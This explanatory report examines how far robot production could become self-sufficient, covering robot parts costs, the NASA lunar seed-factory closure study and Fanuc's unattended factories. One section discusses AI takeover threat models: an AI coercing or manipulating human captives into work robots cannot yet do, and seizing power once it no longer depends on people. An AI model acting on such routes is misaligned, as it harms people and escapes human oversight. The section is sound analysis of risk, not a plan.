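# Robots building robots: how far the production chain can close, and how fast it could grow

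## What would it take for robots to build robots?

Robots are computer-controlled machines that use sensors to correct their own movements. Factories have used them since the 1960s, mostly in the form of industrial arms, which are jointed machines, fixed in place, that weld, paint, lift and assemble. Some of these arms assemble other robots. Humanoids, which have arms and a roughly human shape and move on legs or wheels, are far rarer. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers built about 570,000 arms and 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

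For robots to build robots entirely on their own, machines would have to do all the work between the mine and the finished robot. This chain of work and goods is the production loop, and people still do jobs at many points along it. They dig ore, drive trucks, set up grinding machines, thread cables through joints and repair whatever breaks, including robots. To close the loop, machines would have to take over each of these jobs and also maintain the machines that do them.

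### An arm and a humanoid in pieces

An industrial arm has the simpler design. Its structure is a chain of metal castings from base to wrist. Each joint is moved by an actuator, which contains a motor, a reducer, bearings, drive electronics and an encoder. The reducer is a gearbox that converts the motor's fast, weak rotation into slower rotation with more torque, or turning force. The encoder is a sensor that reports the angle of the motor or the joint. A cabinet beside the arm houses the controller, the computer that converts a desired path for the tool into commands for each motor. Cables connect the cabinet to the arm. Because the arm stays in one place, it runs on mains power and needs no battery.

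In December 2022 the technology-research firm DIGITIMES attributed 70% of an industrial robot's cost to reducers, servo motors (motors that hold a commanded position) and controllers. *Why Are Robot Costs Transparent?*, a blog post by the robot maker Borunte and therefore a weak source, gives the same total, split into 35% for reducers, 20% for servo motors and 15% for the controller. The metal body is part of the remaining 30%.

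A humanoid has more joints and has to carry its own power supply and computer. The G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg. According to Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025), it has 23 joints, with six in each leg, five in each arm and one at the waist. The joints contain permanent-magnet motors, roller bearings and two encoders each, and they are hollow so that wiring can pass through. The robot carries a lithium battery and an eight-core processor. The knee joint in *SURENA IV* (2021), a paper on a full-size humanoid, shows why a joint has two encoders. One, on the motor side, is used to time the current through the windings, and the other, after the gearbox, measures the true position of the limb.

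Commercial makers seldom publish what their parts cost, but *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lists the cost of every part in a humanoid 0.8 metres tall and 16 kg in weight. The total is $4,312 at US prices. The 22 actuators that move the joints cost $3,512, or 81% of the total. The computer costs $129, the battery $70, the aluminium frame $39 and the sensor for tilt and acceleration $13. This is a plastic research robot, so its price is a poor guide to that of an industrial machine.

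### One joint, followed backwards

The larger of the two actuators in the Berkeley robot makes a good specimen, because its parts list is short enough to print whole.

| Part | What it does | US price | Price in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushless drone motor | Turns current into fast rotation | $129 | $124 |
| Motor driver board | Switches current through the windings | $19 | $23 |
| Encoder | Reports the angle | $3 | $1 |
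| Bearings | Let shafts turn under load | $23 | $4 |
| Fasteners | Hold the unit together | $5 | $1 |
| 3D-printed parts | Housing, shafts and reducer | $4 | $1 |
| Cables, connectors, sundries | Carry power and data | $5 | $3 |
| Total | | $188 | $157 |

In final assembly, the outermost layer of the work, someone seats the bearings, fits the motor, stacks the gears, drives the screws and plugs in the cables, then repeats the process for the other 21 joints. Chi and colleagues put the assembly of the whole robot at about three days. A robot that could do this work would still make almost none of this joint. Only $4 of the joint's $188 cost is for parts printed in the workshop, and those begin as purchased plastic. The rest comes from online shops. *Arcadian* (2026), the design of a $6,800 open-source humanoid, takes the same approach. Its builders cut some metal with a waterjet, print other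 parts on desktop machines and buy everything else, with no custom actuators or circuit boards. This makes final assembly easy to copy but leaves the component layer to outside suppliers.

Each component in the table comes from its own factory. The motor is copper wire wound on a steel core, with a ring of magnets. The encoder is a chip, and a driver board holds several more. The board in *An Open Torque-Controlled Modular Robot Architecture for Legged Locomotion Research* (2019) has six layers and carries a microcontroller and two motor-driver chips. The reducer is the only precision part that the Berkeley team makes itself. It can do so only because it chose a cycloidal gear, which spreads the load over many teeth and so tolerates soft plastic and coarse printing. Stronger joints generally need metal. The hip and knee joints in *Design of a Flying Humanoid Robot Based on Thrust Vector Control*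 (2021) use a purchased 50:1 strain wave gear, a compact reducer built around a thin flexing ring. The complete joint weighs 604 grams and delivers up to 30 newton-metres. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers of one type or another, by Denain and Rivière's count.

Making the components requires other machines. Grinders finish the bearing rings, winding machines lay the copper, and placement machines set chips onto boards. Even the cheap, open leg design with the six-layer board needed a machine tool to cut a motor shaft and pulleys from metal stock. Manufacturing requirements vary widely between parts. Denain and Rivière note that reducer makers work to micrometres and need no clean rooms, whereas chipmakers work to nanometres. Some of the machines also need the same kinds of parts they help produce. The desktop printer that makes the joint's housing contains motors, bearings and a circuit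 board, all very similar to the joint's own parts.

For this reason, hardly anyone expects a single robot to copy itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group labels a rough note, treats a set of factories as the unit that replicates, with each factory making "parts for machines which produce parts for machines". Forethought expects many of the workers in these factories to be humanoid robots at first, because today's equipment suits human bodies, and more specialised machines to take over later.

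The bottom layer of the production chain is materials and energy: steel, copper, magnet metals, plastic, and electricity for every stage. Chips may have the longest supply chain. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, traces it in a January 2026 post from mines for high-purity quartz to silicon wafers, the lithography machines that pattern the wafers, and the buildings and power stations that the finished chips need. The supply chain for the $3 encoder in the joint begins in much the same way. This layer is also the most scattered. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee points to loggers, technicians who climb poles to replace fibre-optic cable, and a mine in Chile that needs someone on site for the 1% of the job that its machines cannot do.

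### Taking part, running unattended, needing nobody

Reports about robots building robots conflate claims of very different strength. A robot takes part in building a robot if it does any one step, such as driving the screws into our joint's housing. Robot arms already do this kind of work. Lights-out production is manufacturing that runs for a stated period with nobody on the factory floor. A workshop that prints joint housings all night would qualify, even if people load the plastic in the evening, clear jams in the morning and make the motors elsewhere.

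By Cotra's test, an industry needs nothing from people if its AI systems, chips, power supply and robots could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human dropped dead. Ability alone would not pass this test. If AI could in principle run power stations through robots but people still did the job, suddenly losing those people might leave too few robots in place to keep the grid up. A lights-out factory is therefore evidence about only one part of one layer of the production chain.

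Where a part is made is also a separate question from how much human labour it takes. According to DIGITIMES, Chinese robot makers in 2022 were increasingly buying motors, controllers and strain wave gears at home but still had to import RV reducers, a heavy-duty relative of the cycloidal gear. The foreign plant might already be full of automatic grinders, and building a similar one in China would end the imports without removing any workers from the process. A wire harness, the bundle of cables cut and joined to fit one product, can come from a workshop next door to the robot factory and still be put together by hand. In the Berkeley price list, bearings for the same joint cost $23 in the United States and $4 in China, but you can't tell from either price how many people worked on them.

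Governments that worry about blockades care about imports, but whether robots could do without people depends on labour. A production loop that spans forty countries would be closed in terms of labour if machines did all the work in it. A closure ratio (the share of its own needs that a system makes for itself) can confuse imports with labour unless whoever computes it states what counts as outside the system.

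Building robots also takes labour that a parts list doesn't show, including repair work and know-how that nobody has written down. If a robot's elbow motor wears out after a week, someone has to fix it. Lee thinks today's humanoids lack the skilled hands and the reliable, cheap-to-repair bodies that a self-sufficient AI would need. To illustrate the problem of unwritten know-how, he imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the plants. Cotra responds that companies will train AI on exactly those tasks because it is profitable, and that a generally capable system could work out the rest by trial and error. Nobody has yet tested either answer on a whole chip plant.

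### Why AI safety researchers ask

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) starts from this remark. AI Impacts, a research group, makes a similar argument about AI today, that people run the power plants, so an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. An AI that needs people to build and repair its chips, machines and robots likewise has a reason to keep those people alive and working, whatever its other goals, but a closed production loop would remove that reason.

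Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns this into a bargaining model. Let θ be the AI's independence: the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep if it gave humans nothing and got nothing from them. An AI that cares nothing for people gains at most 1 − θ of its output from their cooperation, so it will give up at most that share of resources to get it. Call *x*ₕ the share that humans need to live as well as they did before AI, and *x̄* the share that keeps human labour and institutions going. An arrangement that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

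θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

If humans need a fifth of all resources, and *x̄* is no larger, the arrangement is possible only while the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without them. At θ = 1 it is impossible. The condition does not include the AI's capability. Even a system far cleverer than any person remains in the arrangement if it cannot get its transformers replaced without humans, which is why the state of robotics and manufacturing matters to the argument. Mohseni names two developments that would end the AI's dependence on humans: robots that close the supply chain for computing, and AI that can do all the work humans do.

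The model is less reassuring than Butler, even while θ is low. The inequality means that a good bargain exists, but an AI with enough bargaining power can still leave people worse off than when they started. Dependence also helps only people whom nobody can undercut. If several identical groups could supply the same work, competition among them would eliminate their gains. By that logic, the sole maker of a vital gear has leverage that harness assemblers in a dozen competing cities mostly lack. Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion with an evolutionary model, in which dependence favours helpful AI only if people direct their support to the systems that helped them, and the effect fades as AI learns to restore itself after failures.

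Matthew Barnett, whose view Mohseni discusses, objects that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI wanted nothing of theirs, but replies that they could lose out without a war, simply by being outbid for land, energy and materials. The claim that independence grows with capability is also an assumption of the model, not a result.

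Another difficulty is that an AI might seize power long before the loop closes. Cotra grants that it could manipulate or coerce people into doing the jobs robots can't yet do. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, but if that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of captives or volunteers would be enough. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers at first, before robots replace them. It also says that the faster robot industry grows, the sooner AI could overthrow humanity, since many routes to a takeover depend on new physical infrastructure.

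Forecasts for full self-sufficiency differ widely. In the *Asterisk* conversation, Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty and has a median of fifty. They disagree about whether today's humanoids are limited mainly by their software or also by their hardware, and about how long the last 1% of each job will take to automate. Cotra wants a map of the entire AI production chain, with a running count of how many people it could lose and still keep running.

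## How is self-sufficiency in manufacturing measured?

A map like the one Cotra wants needs a measure of how much of its own production a system can do. The measure engineers use goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's thought experiment about the logic of a machine that builds copies of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) describe his "kinematic machine" in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study. The machine has an arm, carries its instructions on a memory tape, and moves around in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up parts and checks them, throwing back the wrong ones, until it finds the one its instructions specify. It then finds the next part the same way and joins the two. After adding the last part, it copies its tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches the new machine on.

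The logic is sound, but the machine is given finished parts. A robot that could assemble the Berkeley humanoid from parts ordered online would be a kinematic machine in this sense. How impressive that is depends on what the sea of parts contains. The NASA team imagined a robot that only has to push a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot, which makes "reproduction" trivial. Von Neumann saw this problem and the opposite one, that accounting for every atom involves too much detail to handle. Between these extremes, an engineer can work on the question of how many of the parts in the sea the machine could make. The theorist Michael Arbib called this the fixed point problem of components, according to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of the field.

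### Matter, energy and information

Closure is the degree to which a production system makes everything it needs to copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath divide it by type of input. A system has matter closure if it can process every material and shape every part it consists of. Energy closure means it generates enough power, in the right form, to do so. Information closure means it also controls all the work. A closed system still takes in ore and sunlight from outside, but it gathers them itself.

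A system can also fall short on a single input in different ways. A factory that can grind bearing rings for robot joints at all has qualitative closure for that part. If each copy of the factory needs 4,000 rings and the grinder wears out after 3,000, it lacks quantitative closure. If it can make all 4,000 but takes five years, when everything else is ready in one, it lacks what the NASA team called throughput closure.

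Human labour does not fit neatly into this scheme. The nearest heading is information, since people who steer a factory supply it with control. The team allowed for a factory that ran by itself, one that workers on Earth operated remotely, or one where people lived and helped. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, go further and count any economy that makes all of its own structure as self-replicating, whoever controls it. By that rule the factories of the United States already qualify, and Freitas and Merkle use them as proof that full closure of matter and energy is possible. The proof is fair, but it has no bearing on Cotra's test of doing without people, because those factories rely on many workers.

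The existence of a closed economy also doesn't tell anyone how small one could be. Filling a gap means adding a machine, and the new machine has parts of its own. Suppose that a design starts with *N* kinds of part, and that making each kind brings in, on average, *m* further kinds that were not yet on the list. Those bring in more, and the list grows to

*N*(1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = *N* / (1 − *m*),

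provided that *m* is less than 1. At *m* = 0.5 the list doubles and at 0.9 it grows tenfold. At 1 or above it never ends. Real industry escapes the endless case because machines share parts: a lathe makes shafts for lathes as well as for robots. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, whose 1980 argument Freitas and Gilbreath repeat, reasoned that existing machines contain a finite number of parts, so a finite set of machines must be able to make them all. True, but the finite set might be most of the world's industry. The NASA team conceded that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

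### One parts list, three ratios

A closure ratio expresses self-sufficiency as a single number, which depends heavily on what one counts. The machine below is an invented example with round figures. The workshop that builds it makes the heavy, simple parts and buys the rest.

| Parts | Made in the workshop? | Kinds of part | Mass | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame and covers | Yes | 5 | 70 kg | $800 |
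| Shafts and brackets | Yes | 10 | 16 kg | $1,100 |
| Fasteners | Yes | 15 | 4 kg | $100 |
| Bearings and reducers | No | 8 | 5 kg | $3,000 |
| Motors | No | 2 | 4 kg | $2,000 |
| Electronics and sensors | No | 20 | 1 kg | $3,000 |
| Total | | 60 | 100 kg | $10,000 |

The workshop's closure ratio is 90% by mass, 50% by kinds of part, and 20% by value. These figures are invented too, but DIGITIMES's cost estimate for industrial arms suggests that their order is realistic.

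The mass ratio suits anyone who pays for freight, so designers of space factories favour it. The count of kinds shows how many separate manufacturing problems remain. Value comes closest to measuring the outside work and equipment behind the purchases, but it changes with prices. If the workshop switched to a cheaper supplier of bearings, its closure by value would rise even though it made no more parts itself.

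The count of kinds is the easiest measure to inflate, because it depends on how far one breaks things down into parts. If the electronics arrive as one finished board and count as one part, the table has 41 kinds instead of 60, and the workshop's ratio rises from 50% to 73%. If one instead leaves out the fasteners as trivial, the ratio falls from the original 50% to 33%.

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that can print its own plastic parts, shows how much such choices matter. Alex Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), notes that it can't print the threaded metal rods that stiffen it, or its fastenings, motors, sensors, electronics and controller. A count of parts gives a printed bracket the same weight as a bought motor. It also leaves out assembly, power generation and the collection of raw material. RepRap can't do any of these, so a person has to screw the new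 printer together and order the plastic.

### A 100-tonne seed for the Moon

The NASA volume came out of a ten-week workshop that the agency ran with the American Society for Engineering Education in the summer of 1980. One team designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed", unpack itself in a year, and then produce 100 tonnes of its own components every year. The factory would form a disc 120 metres across, on a floor of basalt slabs that paving robots would make by melting lunar soil with focused sunlight. A canopy of solar cells would cover the site.

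Production starts at a ring-shaped pit, where two 2.2-tonne robot loaders dig up about 4,000 tonnes of soil a year and haul it to the chemical sector. There, machines sort the minerals by their electrical behaviour in liquid and dissolve them in hydrofluoric acid to extract the metals and silicon. The fabrication sector turns these materials into parts. Its main machine is a casting robot that shapes plaster moulds, mostly for aluminium, and a laser trims the castings that need it. A separate plant makes electronics. In the assembly sector, robots fetch parts from a warehouse, fit them together and inspect the result, and mobile robots install the new machines and repair the old ones.

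| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical sector | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication sector | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly sector, with warehouse and transport | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 |

The team assumed the two headline numbers, 100 tonnes and one year, rather than deriving them. It chose the mass because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, earlier studies had reached similar figures, and a former head of NASA had been using it in public. The one-year replication time was a "strawman", a trial value chosen for similar reasons. The team then estimated whether machinery able to copy itself in a year would fit into the 100 tonnes. Since the total came to between 63 and 146 tonnes, it considered feasibility "at least tentatively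 demonstrated".

That is generous, because the low end is 137 kg for the entire fabrication sector, while *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, appendix 5F of the study, puts the electronics plant alone at 7,000 kg. The power estimates are no tighter, ranging from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Some individual estimates rest on better arithmetic. For the mining robots, the team multiplied the soil needed per second (0.127 kg) by the length of a round trip to the pit (28,800 seconds, with half the time set aside for repairs and other jobs). They then added a fifth to keep the loaders from tipping over, which gave 4,400 kg. Even there, the engineer whose mining scheme they had borrowed doubted that a front-end loader could work without a driver, though the team disagreed with him.

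### The search for gaps

The team proposed finding what such a factory is missing by checking whether it can assemble all its own machines, machine all their parts, extract all the materials in those parts and mine all the minerals those materials come from. The checks also cover transport, inspection, storage, repair, computing and power, and each is repeated for quantity and speed. Wherever the factory falls short, the designer adds a machine, changes the design or allows more time, then starts over, because a new machine may have created new gaps. When no gaps remain, the designer does another round to remove surplus capacity. The team thought this method workable in theory but cumbersome, and completed something like it only for the chemistry.

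That work, in appendix 5E, starts with a list of the materials for structures, buildings, electronics and magnets, and adds whatever is needed to produce them. Extracting aluminium from lunar soil requires hydrofluoric acid, so the list must include the acid. The process leaves metal fluorides, and reducing those to metal requires sodium, which comes from sodium hydroxide, so the list must include that too. After several rounds there was nothing new to add, and the list had 18 elements, 12 minerals or mineral types and 11 process chemicals. The team believed the factory could get all of them from the soil.

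Whether it could get enough of them is a calculation. For each element, let *O* be its share of the finished factory by mass, *I* its share of the soil, and *E* the fraction that the chemistry recovers, which the team set at 0.93 throughout. To supply one kilogram of factory with that element, the robots have to dig up

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

kilograms of soil. If they dig only half as much, the factory gets half of what it needs of that element. Adding up the amounts supplied across all the elements gives closure of materials by mass.

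The team tried three mixes of elements for the factory. An 84-element mix copied the materials that American industry consumed in the 1970s, and reached 100% closure only at 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of product. A simpler 28-element mix needed 1,631 kg, and the team's own 18-element design needed 45 kg. All three passed 90% closure at between 2 and 14 kg, because a little soil supplies the common elements and nearly all the digging is for the rare ones.

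Digging more soil also slows replication. Appendix 5E estimates that a factory able to extract all 84 elements would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, so the team designed out exotic elements to meet its one-year target. It assumed 40 kg of soil per kilogram of output, and at that rate hydrogen is the tightest constraint. Lunar soil contains about 50 grams of hydrogen per tonne, so the 4,000 tonnes processed each year yield 200 kg. The team's plan uses all of it, including a 5% reserve for spills, and much of it is in the water that sets the casting robot's plaster. A major leak could jeopardize the whole system, according to the appendix.

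The case for parts is much weaker than the case for materials. A real demonstration would need a list of every screw, spring and rod in the factory, and the team estimated that compiling and analysing one would take tens of thousands of working hours. Appendix 5F instead offers what it calls a plausibility argument. It lists parts common to most machines, such as bolts, shafts, springs and tubes, and proposes that casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining could make most of them. It then assumes that the average part weighs 0.1 kg, which gives a million parts, and that there are a thousand copies of each, which gives a thousand kinds. If the casting robot makes 100 moulds at a time, it has 52 minutes for each batch, or about 30 seconds per mould.

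This shows that the casting robot could make average parts fast enough, but average parts are not usually the bottleneck in a robot factory. The appendix's list of common parts includes bushings but no ball bearings, motors or chips. Plaster casting is accurate to about 0.1 mm over small dimensions and laser cutting to about 0.01 mm per centimetre, whereas makers of robot reducers work to micrometres. The mass of the electronics plant comes from a personal communication. The appendix states that there was not yet a satisfactory answer to whether the factory could make and assemble the parts of its own laser, but suggests that a laser could finish the mirrors for the next one. The authors were encouraged by Fanuc's plan for a plant in which robots would make robots, then about to open in Japan.

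The study cites a closure range of 90–96%, but this comes from three earlier studies of space factories that would make other products, not copies of themselves. The team did not calculate it for its own lunar factory. The remaining 4–10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which "might include" microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The team's own goal, as Freitas and Merkle later described it, was 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily of information, with chips made on site. The study has a rough calculation for chemical elements and an argument from typical parts for everything the factory would build out of them, but no overall closure ratio for the seed.

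### What a tonne of outside parts supports

High closure by mass is attractive because outside parts go a long way. If a system makes a share *c* of its own mass, each tonne of new machinery contains 1 − *c* tonnes of outside parts. One tonne of outside parts is therefore enough for

1 / (1 − *c*)

tonnes of machinery. That is 10 tonnes at 90% closure, 25 at 96%, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. Friedman, an engineer whom Freitas and Merkle quote, made the same point about solar cells on the Moon: at 96% closure, the rocket has to carry 25 times less. The gains also get larger towards the end. Going from 50% to 55% closure raises the leverage from 2 to 2.2, but going from 90% to 95% doubles it, and so does going from 99% to 99.5%.

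The formula assumes a continuing supply of outside parts. If a factory loses access to chips, it can build no more complete machines once its stock runs out, whether its closure is 99% or 50%. A fixed yearly supply also limits how many machines it can build each year. But high leverage makes stockpiling easy. With 100 tonnes of outside parts in a warehouse, a system at 99% closure could build another 10,000 tonnes of machinery before a refusal to sell had any effect.

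So the last few per cent are worth the most, but they are also the hardest to close. Rare elements are one reason, as the soil calculation shows, but electronics are a bigger one. Friedman's explanation is that it takes many tonnes of machinery to make a few ounces of chips, which is why microelectronics top everyone's list of outside parts. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio of equipment weight to product weight at roughly 35,000 to 1. A small factory needs only a few ounces of chips but has to carry the whole plant to make them, and in the NASA design that plant would take up 7% of the seed. Speed is not the obstacle, since Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine finishing a chip every minute would make its own weight in chips in 24 days. Precision parts are similar, because a bearing that weighs a few grams still needs a grinder and instruments to check the result. All this equipment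 contains bearings, sensors and chips of its own, which make the parts list longer still. A larger economy can use such plants to supply far more machines, so the last few per cent should be easier to close for a continent than for a moon base.

### Is nearly closed good enough?

Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, calls near-100% closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue for self-replication, and his figures for launch costs show why. He assumes that landing a kilogram on the Moon costs $2 million, so a one-tonne seed costs $2 billion. If the copies need nothing from Earth, the launch cost falls to $2,000 per kilogram of machinery after 1,000 copies, and to $2 after a million. But at 99% closure, every new kilogram contains 10 grams from Earth, which cost $20,000 to deliver, so the launch cost per kilogram can't fall below that however many copies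 are made.

Ellery would close the gap by needing fewer things. He rules out a chip foundry, which uses around 30 different physical and chemical processes, and proposes vacuum tubes instead of chips. His motors would use coils throughout instead of rare-earth magnets, which lunar soil can't realistically supply. Light sensors would contain selenium, and simple analogue circuits that imitate neurons would replace computers. The programme is ingenious, but most of it had not been built by 2016. Ellery's group had steered a desktop robot around obstacles with a circuit of two such neurons. It had also printed the steel layers of a motor core, though not a complete motor, and an earlier prototype had suffered from friction between its coarsely printed plastic parts. Giving up chips would also mean giving up modern computers and software, which would presumably be useful to a robot workforce.

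Freitas and Zachary (1981) made the older case for tolerating imports. Reporting on the NASA work, they concluded that it may well be more economical to stop at 90–95% closure and import the rest, reserving full closure for cases where it is desired or required. With the American mix of materials, the final tenth of closure raises the amount of soil dug per kilogram of product from at most 14 kg to nearly 3,000 kg, and a few light shipments from Earth could replace all of that extra digging. Whether importing is better than full closure depends on the price of delivery. On Earth, where simple chips and freight are cheap, hardly any factory would save money by making its own chips, so the economic case for imports is much stronger than on the Moon.

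In judging whether machines still depend on people, who can withhold a part matters much more than the price of delivering it. Ellery's lunar factory would deliberately rely on Earth for sodium and chlorine, imported as ordinary salt, so that people could prevent uncontrolled replication by stopping shipments. The factory would recycle these reagents, and the mass of salt would be tiny compared with that of the machines. But this safeguard works only while the factory has no other source, and the NASA team's chemical sector was designed to extract both elements from lunar soil.

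## What do Fanuc's unattended factories do without people?

The robot factory announcement that encouraged the NASA team came from Fanuc, a Japanese company that makes industrial robot arms, the motors that move them and electronic controls for machine tools (powered machines that shape metal). Fanuc presented its plan at a robotics conference in Tokyo in September 1980. As Freitas and Zachary reported, the company expected the plant to produce about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with only 100 supervisory staff. Within five years it hoped to reach $300 million a year with 200 people, less than a tenth of the workforce an ordinary machine factory would need for the same output. Other Japanese plans were just as ambitious. A mid-1970s study for the trade ministry described a crew of ten running a factory that would normally need about 750 workers, and listed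 "self-reproduction" among the factory's goals.

The figures for Fanuc were forecasts, and the company's own account of what followed is more modest. The timeline in Fanuc's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) describes unmanned machining at night in the 1980 factory, meaning that machines kept cutting metal parts after the workers went home. Fanuc's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* calls the work of a sheet metal factory that opened in 2000 the company's first attempt at full automation, which implies that the 1980 plant was not fully automatic.

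### From one night to thirty days

The machine-tool maker Yamazaki also machined at night. In 1981, Hazelhurst's *Japan builds factory with no workers* reported that hundreds of Western business people were visiting the town of Oguchi, where Yamazaki ran its plant through the night without workers. Time's *Brave new world at the factory* describes a Yamazaki plant at midnight, with machines milling eight-ton castings in the dark while a night watchman walked around with a flashlight.

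The runs then got longer. *Introduction to FANUC CELL 60 and its application* (Lee, Ono and Lee, 1993) describes a Fanuc system that machined parts for 72 hours without people, enough to cover a weekend. According to Fanuc's timeline, 720 hours of continuous unmanned operation became possible in 2002 with its "robot cells", each of which has one or more machine tools and a robot that loads and unloads them.

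That figure is still unusual. Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) praised the automation at DS3, a plant run by the machine-tool maker Okuma, for allowing up to 72 hours of unmanned operation. In part of that plant, operators make small batches during the day and robots machine medium-sized ones at night.

### A part on its way through the plant

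Fanuc makes almost all its products at four sites in Japan. According to Fanuc, its headquarters in Oshino, near Mount Fuji, assembles robots, motors, machine-tool controls and amplifiers, which supply power to the motors. Mibu also makes controls, motors and amplifiers, partly as insurance against an earthquake or heavy snow at Oshino. Tsukuba machines robot parts and assembles robots, and Hayato makes the sensors for the motors.

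Fanuc has shipped more than 350,000 of its R-2000, a large robot arm, according to its *Notice of Convocation of the 57th Ordinary General Meeting of Shareholders* (2026). A metal part for this arm starts in the Tsukuba machining factory, which opened in 2018. Fanuc's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how robots there first find and grasp a raw part in a container of loose ones, a task called "bin picking". Driverless vehicles then carry the part between machining, finishing and inspection, and a conveyor delivers it to the robot factory next door.

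The arm's motors have a similar production line. In a factory that has been running since June 2024, an automatic warehouse sends raw parts for shafts and flanges to the machining cells. A robot loads each part into a lathe, which spins the metal against a cutting tool, or into a grinder. Cleaning, inspection and shipping are also automatic. Elsewhere, robots cast and press other motor parts.

An unattended machine also needs to detect its own bad work. Fanuc monitors its machining factories for changes in accuracy but gives few details. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) explains how this works at Fabco-Air, a Florida company that makes pneumatic parts. A robot takes each finished part to a camera system that measures it. If a tool has broken, the system can stop the machine or keep it running and set the bad parts aside. If the tool is only worn, a Fanuc controller shifts the tool's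 position to compensate.

How much people do after machining varies between factories. The table follows Fanuc's *Introduction of Factories*, the company's current description of each plant.

| Factory | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Fetch parts, assemble, test, pack | No role described |
| Amplifiers | Every step from mounting circuit boards to testing | No role described |
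| Robots | Carry assembled robots to the test area and test them | Assembly not described |
| Small machining centres | Assemble the tool changers | Assemble spindles alongside robots |
| Plastic-moulding and wire-cutting machines | Help to assemble heavy parts | Assemble heavy parts together with robots |

Fanuc describes how assembled robot arms travel to the test area and run continuously there, but it doesn't claim that robots assemble them. It does make that claim for its motors, which are smaller and simpler. For its other large machines, it describes people working with collaborative robots, which are arms designed to share a workspace with humans. People probably still do much of the final assembly of Fanuc's arms, although the company's description doesn't confirm this.

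### What keeps a cell running

A machining cell can run unattended only while it has raw parts, working tools and somewhere to put its output. If a part takes ten minutes to machine, a 720-hour run needs 4,320 raw parts and space for the same number of finished ones. A rack beside a lathe can't hold that many, so the length of the run depends heavily on storage and transport.

Fanuc's 720-hour system relied on a material-handling system that Tetsuro Mori had created at another company, Seibu Electric, according to Kusuda's *Direct input and output system* (2008). Kusuda, who interviewed Mori, calls it an integral part of the unmanned factory and complains that other reports discuss only the intelligent robots. In Fanuc's current motor-parts factory, the warehouse connects directly to the cells, so nobody has to carry stock to each machine. Machines also do two smaller jobs that could otherwise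 stop a run. They top up the cutting fluid and, when the next part has a different shape, change the jaws that hold the metal in the lathe.

The sheet metal factory, which makes cabinets for robot controllers, is a better guide to how hard the remaining problems are, because Fanuc describes what went wrong there. When its first building opened in 2000, robots cut, bent, welded and painted the metal, but they handled parts inefficiently and the line had frequent small stoppages. For the second building, in 2011, Fanuc changed the layout and added storage between steps so that a delay at one machine didn't stop the next one. It also gave the robots cameras and used a different arm that had far fewer cable problems. The third building, in 2016, added automatic checks of bending angles and welds.

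Fanuc began operating a rebuilt version of the first building in 2022. The company replaced some cabled devices with wireless ones, again to avoid cable trouble, and added equipment that does one maintenance job, cleaning the bending dies. The rebuilt building has 40% more production capacity than the third. Fanuc has worked on this one fairly simple product for more than twenty years, and its stated goal is still to run for long hours "with minimal staff" rather than with none.

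Yamafuji (2009), in *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots*, explains that even if machines do all the direct work, a factory still needs some staff who can restore production when something goes wrong. Yamafuji calls this remaining work "a human island" and proposes intelligent robots to take it over.

### Fifty robots a day

The best-known claim about Fanuc is that its robots build about 50 robots every 24 hours and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. The claim dates back to a June 2003 article by Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield in the magazine Business 2.0. They quoted Gary Zywiol, a vice president of Fanuc's American robot business, as saying that the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights.

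Later articles repeat the claim without updating it. Design World, a trade magazine, describes Fanuc's robots as replicating themselves around the clock in 22 factories with no humans present, which goes further than the original article. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from the American trade body AMT, gives the figures of 50 robots and 30 days in the present tense, 18 years after that article. Machine Design repeated both figures in 2023 but attributed them only to "one estimate".

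The 30-day figure has a factual basis in the 720 hours (30 days) that Fanuc attributes to its robot cells, but Fanuc's factory descriptions place those cells in machining. Someone most likely combined the production rate of a robot plant with the longest run of a machining cell, which makes it sound as if whole robots came off the line for a month with nobody there. Thirty days was also a maximum. For its machining factories, Fanuc now promises unmanned operation for "long hours, including nights and weekends".

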